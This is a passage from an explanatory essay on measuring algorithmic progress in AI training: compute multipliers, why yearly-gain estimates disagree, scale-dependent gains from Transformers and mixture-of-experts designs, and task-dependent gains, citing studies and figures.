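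These experiments prove that loss does not determine skill, but they are weak evidence of how often models with the same loss differ in skill in practice. No developer trains a model to be less useful, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching the minimum loss on real text is not currently feasible. Far from that minimum, a model that has learned more about language can usually achieve a lower loss.

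More ordinary training choices can matter too, such as weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models. Models in the same group have the same family, size and amount of training data per parameter, and differ only in weight decay. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, some models with similar pretraining loss had different accuracy, and in three of the groups a model with lower loss sometimes did worse than one with higher loss.

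Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimiser settings hardly mattered. Their result probably differs because they tested models straight after pretraining, while the weight decay experiments tested them after further training. Two models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how much they improve with further training. Since developers now fine-tune nearly every model they release, a loss-matched multiplier may leave out a difference that users will notice.

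That explanation does not cover every exception. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares methods that save memory by restricting the form of a model's parameters or of the updates to them. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every model size, but CoLA did better in several benchmark categories at two of the sizes, with no fine-tuning involved. Across 90 checkpoints, the correlation between perplexity-based predictions and benchmark results was about 0.87. That is high enough to spot a large improvement, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation in scores unexplained, so loss is an unreliable way to choose between two similar recipes.

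Together, the experiments support matching models on loss when the architecture changes but the data stay the same. The evidence is weakest for new data, which Ho suspects caused most of the recent gain.

### The level of performance

Even with one benchmark and one way of scoring it, the multiplier depends on the score at which the researcher compares the models. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their threshold. An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* gives the time it took for the compute requirement to halve at other thresholds on the same photograph-labelling test:

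| Share of photographs labelled correctly | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The longest halving time, 7.72 months, is more than eleven times the shortest, 0.67 months. The difference is far larger when they are converted to yearly gains, which are about 3-fold for the longest and 250,000-fold for the shortest.

An easy threshold makes new recipes look unimpressive, because early models could reach it with moderately more compute. At a hard threshold, early models might need an arbitrarily large amount, so nearly all the improvement is credited to the new recipe. Most of the change in the table comes between 84% and 88%. The best models trained without extra data were then at about 87%, so the last row is at the edge of what anyone had achieved. The 250,000 mostly reflects that the old recipes were close to their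 limit, so the fifth premise was about to fail.

Language models show the same sensitivity, though to a lesser degree. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked directly for later models that matched the loss of GPT-2, Gopher and Megatron-LM, they found halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. Their main analysis avoids choosing a threshold by fitting one formula to all the data. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* explains that this in effect averages over thresholds, but that it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

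Ho, Denain and colleagues ran a similar check on their capability scale by finding successive models that reached the same narrow band of capability with less and less compute. The yearly gain ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the band. The largest values came from the middle of the scale and the smallest from the top, so a ceiling on the old recipes cannot be the explanation. With only 6 to 12 models in each band, chance probably accounts for much of the spread, and the researchers regard the method as quite unreliable. In their example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of progress and projecting it over a year gives a multiplier of 5^12, or about 240 million.

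## Why estimates of the yearly gain disagree

Published estimates of the yearly compute multiplier differ widely. In Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, the error bars on the pretraining estimates run from about 1.1 to 300. Over five years, better recipes would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.6 at the low end and more than two trillion at the high end.

The central estimates are closer together, mostly between 3 and 20. Ho attributes the wide error bars mainly to a shortage of good data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate quickly.

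Researchers also cannot observe progress in recipes directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method with how economists measure technology. Economists calculate how much growth the measured inputs explain and attribute the rest to technical progress. That remainder also includes any errors in the calculation, such as a wrong estimate of how much extra compute improves capability.

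Estimates also depend on the method. The approach Ho calls "lines on a graph" fits a line through the few models that reached one capability level, and it gives noisy results. The approach he calls "fancy statistics" fits one formula to all the models, so its answer depends on whether the formula is right. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a gain of 6× a year with their main method and 20× with an alternative regression, while the median of their direct comparisons was about 10×.

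The range reported for a single study can also change. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues originally reported an interval equivalent to about 2 to 6 a year. Ho's review gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 for the same work, calculated with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range as the original, citing a 2024 study.

Ho's own best guess is a tenfold gain each year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. He believes the gain is severalfold a year mainly because different approaches all lead to that conclusion. He also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute but did much better on MMLU, which implies a twofold to fivefold gain each year.

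The approaches agree, but this is only moderately reassuring because they all rely on records of existing models and share many of the same weaknesses. Ho himself finds a tenfold yearly gain hard to reconcile with how little models have changed. That rate implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, though their designs are fairly similar. He credits better data and a few changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

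### When better labs use less data

The formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used assumes that all labs have equally good recipes in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result. He simplifies the formula to consider only the amount of training data:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

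As before, $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $Y$ is the year, and $B$ and $Y_0$ are constants. $\beta$ measures how strongly extra data lowers the loss, and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ measures how much the loss falls each year when the amount of data is fixed. The researcher cannot observe the last term, $\epsilon$, which is how much better a lab's methods are than normal for that year. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$.

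Labs with better methods may use less data because they can beat their competitors without a huge training set. Models trained on little data would then do surprisingly well, making data look less useful than it is. The researcher's estimate of $\beta$ would be too low, and dividing by it would make progress look too fast. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, progress would look too slow. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. In his simulations, the estimate for a true rate of 45% a year was 93% when the correlation between methods and data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

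Whitfill then estimates how large the error might be. Experiments that varied the amount of data while keeping methods fixed gave a $\beta$ of about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. This rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain, so dividing it by nine reduces a threefold yearly gain to a factor of $3^{1/9}$, or about 1.13.

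Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and its assumption is probably too strong. The experimental $\beta$ describes how fast loss falls towards a floor, but the formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues prefer has no floor. Total loss falls more slowly, in percentage terms, than the part above the floor, so the two exponents would differ even without selection.

The calculation also corrects $\beta$ but not $\beta_{\text{year}}$. In Whitfill's model, more data and better methods together account for the whole yearly fall in loss, so attributing more of the fall to data leaves less for methods. With $\beta$ at 0.37, methods would account for some of the fall only if training sets had grown by less than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. Selection may well explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Ho still considers the criticism potentially devastating for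 his estimate.

One way to avoid the problem is to study cases where every developer has the same data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants all use the same text and the same eight chips, and the model's size is essentially fixed. Treating the contest as a stand-in for progress since GPT-2, Gundlach gets a gain of about 1.6 a year, or 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data. Both figures are well above 1.13, though the models are tiny and some of the winning techniques probably would not help larger ones.

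### Catch-up and frontier progress

Estimates also disagree because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

Suppose a lab trains the world's best model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, a competitor matches it with 10^24 FLOP by training on the first model's answers. Catch-up progress that year was tenfold. But frontier progress could have been zero, because there is no better model to copy from, and the same method may not help anyone use 10^25 FLOP to build something better than the original.

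The highest well-known estimate is of catch-up progress. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he kept only the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line implied a 16× gain per year, and an average weighted by his own judgment implied about 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a gain of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

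The yearly gains for individual lines ranged from a factor of about 2 at one level to 30,000 at another. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. The line was so steep because xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute to reach that level, not because recipes had improved that much in a week.

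One critic argued that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Their developers had made up for inefficient methods with more compute, which makes these models easier to catch up with than efficient ones. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim and agreed that 3 a year was too low for catch-up progress, but still considered the method unreliable. Because the median did not change, it is the better figure to use, though newer models may also owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks or to working longer at run time.

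The distinction matters when policy papers use these estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The compute needed to reproduce a dangerous model would take more than six years to fall a thousandfold at the low end of that range, and about 20 months at the high end. Catch-up progress is the right measure for the risk the paper raises, that people could train such models on small, unmonitored clusters. But a forecaster who used 60 to predict the abilities of next year's largest model could be badly wrong.

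### Where hardware ends and software begins

Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year raises a different problem, because he measures compute multipliers in dollars. For example, a multiplier of 2 lets a company spend $5 million to get what used to cost $10 million. He counts running a model more efficiently on its chips as one source of such gains, and writes that new generations of hardware have "the same effect". His wording suggests that his estimate includes both, though he doesn't say so explicitly. If it does, and chips deliver about 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, the gain from everything else is only about threefold.

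A forecaster who multiplies Amodei's fourfold yearly gain by the growth in FLOP per dollar may therefore count the better chips twice. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that Amodei's figure itself involves some double counting. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would total about 16,000-fold. Because Amodei gave the fourfold figure only as the current rate, Byrnes uses a total of at least 3,000-fold, and still finds it far too large to have come from algorithms.

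One of Byrnes's examples concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a training run achieves. A company runs its chips at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, and the added communication between them lowers utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%, which they might reasonably call a 1.5-fold gain. If the company doubled its chips, it now performs twice as many FLOP as before, but multiplying that doubling by the engineers' 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold gain.

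A commenter on Byrnes's essay posted utilisation figures that are consistent with this: 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40% in 2024 for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Engineers have apparently worked hard to keep utilisation roughly level as clusters grew. Utilisation can never exceed 100%, so it cannot keep compounding either. But none of this shows that Amodei counted anything twice. His multipliers may include better data, for example. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, says he remains confused about what Amodei meant.

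Utilisation also affects estimates of training compute. When a developer does not publish a total, Epoch AI may multiply chip-days by the chip's maximum speed and an assumed utilisation, typically 30 to 50%. If a researcher assumes 30% and the true figure is 50%, the model used 1.7 times as much compute as estimated, so its recipe will look 1.7 times as efficient as it was.

Even a correct count of FLOP can mislead, because not all FLOP are alike. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, more coarsely, in 8, and modern chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends counting every operation the same, whatever its precision. (The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers.)

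Suppose a lab switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and performs twice as many operations in the same time on the same chips. The lower precision does some harm, so the resulting model is only as good as one trained with 1.8 times the original number of 16-bit operations. Under the Forum's rule, training compute has doubled and the compute multiplier is 0.9. The recipe seems to have got worse, even though the lab now gets 1.8 times as much effective compute from the same chips in the same time.

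This is likely to become a practical problem, because comparisons will often mix 16-bit and 8-bit runs until 8-bit training becomes standard. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* estimates that this could happen by around 2028.

### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from making better use of the chips, and 8 from better data.

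The yearly gain depends on which of these factors a researcher includes:

| Factors included | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | 5 | 1.3 |
| Learning methods and data | 40 | 1.7 |
| Learning methods, data and optimisation | 100 | 1.9 |
| All four, including hardware | 600 | 2.5 |

Effective compute corresponds to the second row, because optimisation in this sense reduces chip time rather than the number of FLOP. Amodei's dollar-based definition is closer to the last row.

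Byrnes says the split is a guess that he did not check in detail. The factor of 6 has some support, since a 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar compounds to about 6 over seven years. He chose the other three factors to be plausible and to bring the total to 600, so if one is too high, another must be too low.

Gundlach makes a similar calculation for an earlier replication, in which Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model for $672 in 2024. He attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware and 3 to using fewer FLOP, which leaves a little over 2 for better use of the chips. He warns that his inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

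Gundlach's hardware factor is larger than Byrnes's even though it covers two fewer years. Gundlach compares a Google chip system from 2019, which performed 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, with Nvidia's H100, which performs 1,979 trillion for $3.44, an 11-fold improvement per dollar. But the H100's standard speed for 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second. Using that speed would reduce the improvement to 5.5-fold and double the factor attributed to better use of the chips.

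## Gains that change with scale and with the baseline

Most estimates of the yearly gain assume that a better recipe multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every budget. Scaling laws show when this assumption holds. Suppose an old recipe and a new one have the same loss floor. With $C$ FLOP, the loss above that floor is $a_1 C^{-p_1}$ under the old recipe and $a_2 C^{-p_2}$ under the new one. The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ set the height of the two curves, and the exponents $p_1$ and $p_2$ set how fast they fall.

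Take an old model trained with $C$ FLOP. The new recipe matches it with a different amount, $C'$, for which

$$a_2 (C')^{-p_2} = a_1 C^{-p_1}.$$

Solving for $C'$ and dividing $C$ by it gives the multiplier:

$$M_{\text{old}}(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/p_2} C^{\,1 - p_1/p_2}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier does not depend on $C$. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. If it has the smaller one, the multiplier shrinks, and with enough compute the new recipe becomes worse than the old one.

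Effective compute uses the opposite comparison, which starts from a new model trained with $C$ FLOP. The same algebra gives

$$M_{\text{new}}(C) = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/p_1} C^{\,p_2/p_1 - 1} = M_{\text{old}}(C)^{\,p_2/p_1}.$$

At any budget, the multiplier in one direction is the multiplier in the other raised to the power $p_2/p_1$. If that ratio is 1.33, a multiplier of 2 becomes 2.5, which hardly matters, but a multiplier of 100 becomes about 450. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* suggested that the two directions would differ most for recipes many years apart, but added that there was little reliable experimental evidence.

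### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, compares two designs for a language model. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

The researchers trained LSTMs and modern Transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text. The largest models had between 20 and 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

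They then fitted a curve to each design, with the floor set at 1.9. The LSTM's constant is 39.7 and its exponent 0.067. For an early Transformer, which they rebuilt with older components, the values are 74.9 and 0.089. Putting these into the two formulas gives the early Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM:

| Budget in FLOP | Transformer matches an LSTM that used this budget | LSTM matches a Transformer that used this budget |
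|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 22 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 70 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 220 | 1,300 |

Only the top rows are close to the compute budgets used in the experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their trend line's value for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. They attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else.

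Replacing an LSTM with a well-balanced early Transformer gives a gain of about 1,300, the product of the factors 352 and 3.7. At the same budget, the formulas give about 1,400 for an LSTM matching the Transformer, but only about 230 for a Transformer matching the LSTM. The published total therefore measures how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 Transformer. The total is about 600 when it measures how much less compute a modern recipe would need to match an LSTM trained on the 2023 budget.

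The factor of 3.7 also depends on scale, but less regularly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues take Hoffmann's scaling law as correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following the older advice. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP. The multiplier falls to almost exactly 1 at 10^19, where a test would have shown almost no benefit from the newer advice, then rises to 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 9 at 2 × 10^23.

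The first version of the paper gave larger totals of 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025, which some sources still use. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, quotes the 21,400. In a summary, MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, attributes 91% of the gains up to 2025 to the Transformer and the rebalancing. Because the gains multiply, that percentage is a share of the logarithm of the total. By the same measure, the two changes account for 88% of the gains in the newer figures for 2023, so the revision halved the 2023 total but barely changed its composition.

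### Growth that depends on the baseline

Suppose a developer trains a new model each year with more compute but the same recipe, a modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design. Such a network contains many blocks called experts but uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense network uses all its parameters for every token.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, this developer's compute multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. Budgets on their trend line grow about 4.2-fold a year, and the early Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM rises roughly with the cube root of the budget, so it grows about 1.6-fold a year. The same models' multiplier does not grow when measured against dense Transformers, because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale.

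In a study that relates performance to publication dates, this kind of growth can easily look like a stream of discoveries. Compute has grown over time, so the regression may attribute gains to research done in 2023 when they come from a 2017 invention and larger budgets. Forethought uses the first version's numbers to show how much this could matter. With budgets fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time of efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the Transformer.

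The assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of a factor of 2 is doubtful. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute as a power law. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, they predicted an advantage of more than a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP. To check, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion.

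This check supports the size of the gain at one scale, but not the claim that the gain grows with scale. Both models also trained on the same trillion tokens, though each might have done better with a different split of compute between model size and data. Still, a constant gain of 2x now looks too low, and Forethought cites another study that estimates 20x at only 10^20 FLOP. If the gain grows with scale, the imaginary developer also makes some progress measured against dense Transformers. Measured against its own recipe, however, its multiplier is 1 every year, regardless of the size of the mixture-of-experts gain.

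### Why separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also tested individual improvements in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They put back one older component at a time, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Changing how and where the network rescales its internal values gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser gave 1.67, a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17. Changing the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) made less than 5% difference.

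They then put back four of the old components at once: the rescaling method, the position marking, the activation function and the learning rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The second shortfall is not independent evidence, because the 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by a gain of about 6 for replacing the LSTM with the early Transformer.

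The researchers suggest that an old component does more harm among modern ones than it did in its original model. Suppose two new components give a fourfold gain together but none separately. Removing either one from the new model loses the whole gain, so multiplying the results of the two ablations would suggest a combined gain of 16 times. Adding either one to the old model gains nothing, so the two additions would suggest no combined gain. Separate measurements can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which model the researcher starts from.

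The gain from some improvements also depends on the model's architecture. The Adam optimiser helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers, so no single figure for Adam's gain applies to both.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the early one, much closer to the predicted 3.55. In their total for 2023, they scale the separate gains down to fit the 1.33 figure.

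### Small models and a long extrapolation

The study's weakest point is how far it extrapolates from its experiments to reach its headline number. The largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule that training compute is about $6ND$, so the 2023 figure extends that curve about 60,000-fold. The LSTM curve has to be extended much further, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

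Over that distance, small errors in the exponents have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the constants fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less fair because it also moves the curves away from the losses they observed.

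A 25% error is quite possible, since it amounts to only about 0.006. The researchers note that published exponents for Transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.154, mostly because of differences in data and tokenizers. Using the same data and tokenizer for both designs removes that source of error, but not the effect of poor tuning. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent far less time learning to scale LSTMs than Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

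Small differences in fitted exponents matter even for changes that the study treats as independent of scale. The exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the early one. Taken literally, that difference would nearly double the modern version's advantage between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

The study includes no experiments on data, which may account for part of the difference between its estimate of 3,360 and the widely quoted 22,000. But the 22,000 is itself an extrapolation, so the difference can't be used to measure how much improvements in data contributed. The finding that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs is better supported, because an earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol found the same.

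Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested changes to the Transformer itself at larger scales. In their most successful design, the network starts training with fewer layers. Partway through, they copy its middle layers and then train the copies separately. The researchers tuned each design on its own, and this design's multiplier over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20.

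They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. They put the multiplier at 1.8 for that run and project 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. The 1.8 still relies on extending the standard Transformer's curve, but the extension is far shorter than in the LSTM comparison. Scale-dependent gains therefore continued after the Transformer arrived, though this one is far smaller than the factor of 352.

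Chen and colleagues also found that one of their simpler designs has a better exponent than the standard Transformer when both are well tuned, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the design with the standard Transformer's settings. Poor tuning could likewise make an LSTM appear to scale worse than it does.

### Two classes of advance

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm at small scales but help a lot at large ones. From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, and class both as compute-dependent. They class rotary position encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7 each.

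These estimates are probably somewhat high because they come largely from the papers that introduced each method. Gundlach and colleagues find that such papers report significantly larger gains than later comparisons do. In their own experiments, they measured a gain of 1.44 for rotary encoding.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on Transformers with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added methods to a baseline and measured how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss:

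| Method added | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The top two methods are supposed to be compute-dependent, and their results did improve with model size, although neither beat the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on these numbers they also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction.

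In this experiment, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the gains from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, while the measured combined gains were 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the methods may reinforce one another, but the combined gains are slightly below the products. This doesn't contradict the large shortfall in the ablations, because those removed different components from a modern model, while this experiment added components to an older baseline.

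The measurements are rough. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, but the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly each version learns at the start. The larger model with sparse attention also reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which under the paper's method should give a multiplier of at least 1, not the reported 0.96. Two model sizes are too few to tell a steady trend from noise, so it is hard to assign any of these methods to a class.

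## Whether gains are the same across tasks

Compute multipliers can depend on the task as well as on scale. Experiments that compare recipes on several tasks often find unequal gains. However, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too, which is the best argument for a single index.

### Photographs, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown looked at several tasks in their 2020 paper. For their main result, they worked out how much compute various published image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 4 passes and about half as many operations per photograph, so it used 44 times less compute. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and counting only those would reduce the gain from 44 times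 to 30.

For translation and games, Hernandez and Brown relied on estimates of training costs. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A Transformer run three years later took 3.3 × 10^18 and reached Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through, so it needed 61 times less compute. The full set of comparisons is:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Doubling time |
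|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44 | 16 months |
| Labelling photographs, higher accuracy | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | 10 | 17 months |
| English to French | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 6 months |
| English to French, higher quality | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | A later rerun | 5 | 25 days |

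The doubling times imply a yearly gain of about 1.7-fold for matching AlexNet and 4-fold for matching Seq2Seq. The figures for games are much less reliable. A fivefold gain in two months would compound to about 16,000-fold in a year, but OpenAI's summary of the paper gives the interval for Dota as three months, which lowers the yearly figure to 625-fold. The original Dota system also spent some of its training compute adapting to game updates about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown warn that the games results mostly reflect the work of one research group over a short time.

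These figures compare different pairs of systems over different periods, so they don't show how much the same change of recipe helps on different tasks. Translation may have improved faster than image labelling because it had more room for improvement, or because the Transformer was an unusually good idea. Hernandez and Brown thought most of the techniques behind the gain on photographs were not specific to images. They expected similar rates of improvement on other tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress. They were less sure about tasks outside that group, such as some kinds of reasoning, where the same techniques might bring only small gains.

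### Mixture-of-experts models and memorised facts

A better test is to train two designs on the same data and compare them on several tasks. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) did this for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model's compute per token depends largely on its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for that token, while its total number of parameters limits how much it can store.

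The researchers trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 63 billion tokens each, using general text for some models and mathematics for others. Most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 8 and 64 experts per layer, and all of them used two experts for each token. The mixture-of-experts models did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, but worse on common-sense and mathematics questions.

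For recall, this saves a lot of compute. Every model read the same amount of text, so a model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token needs roughly a tenth of the training compute of a dense model of the same total size. If the two do equally well on factual questions, the compute multiplier for recall is about 10. The multiplier for mathematics must be lower, because the dense model does better on it.

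The contrast was clearer in two artificial tasks. In one, models memorised phone books of random names and numbers, and were scored on the largest book they could recall with more than 90% accuracy. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters recalled a larger book than a dense model with ten times as many. The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Adding experts did not reliably help there, and the number of active parameters predicted accuracy better than the total number did.

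The likely reason is that different experts can store different facts, and the model only has to use the right one. Jelassi and colleagues prove a version of this for single-layer networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dense network needs about $n$ parameters to memorise $n$ examples, but a mixture-of-experts network of width $m$ can do so with about $\sqrt{nm}$ active parameters. For a million examples and a width of 1,000, that is about 32,000 instead of a million. Finding a path is harder to divide among experts. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a single-layer network below a certain width cannot solve some problems of this kind, however many experts it has.

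Jelassi and colleagues also compared models with equal perplexity. The mixture-of-experts models did better on factual questions and about the same on reasoning. So if a mixture-of-experts model reaches a given loss with a fifth of the compute, its multiplier is about 5 on reasoning but more than 5 on factual recall.

A later study, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025), found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active compute reasoned more accurately. On that evidence, a multiplier calculated by matching loss overstates the gain from mixture-of-experts models on reasoning, as well as understating it on recall. The two studies disagree about reasoning at equal loss, but both imply that the design helps recall more than reasoning.

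### Copying from a long text

The relative performance of some designs varies even more from task to task. A Transformer's working memory grows with the text it reads, while a state-space model such as Mamba, like an LSTM, keeps only a summary of fixed size. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) trained both kinds of model, with about 160 million parameters each, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers learned the task from a hundred times fewer examples than Mamba.

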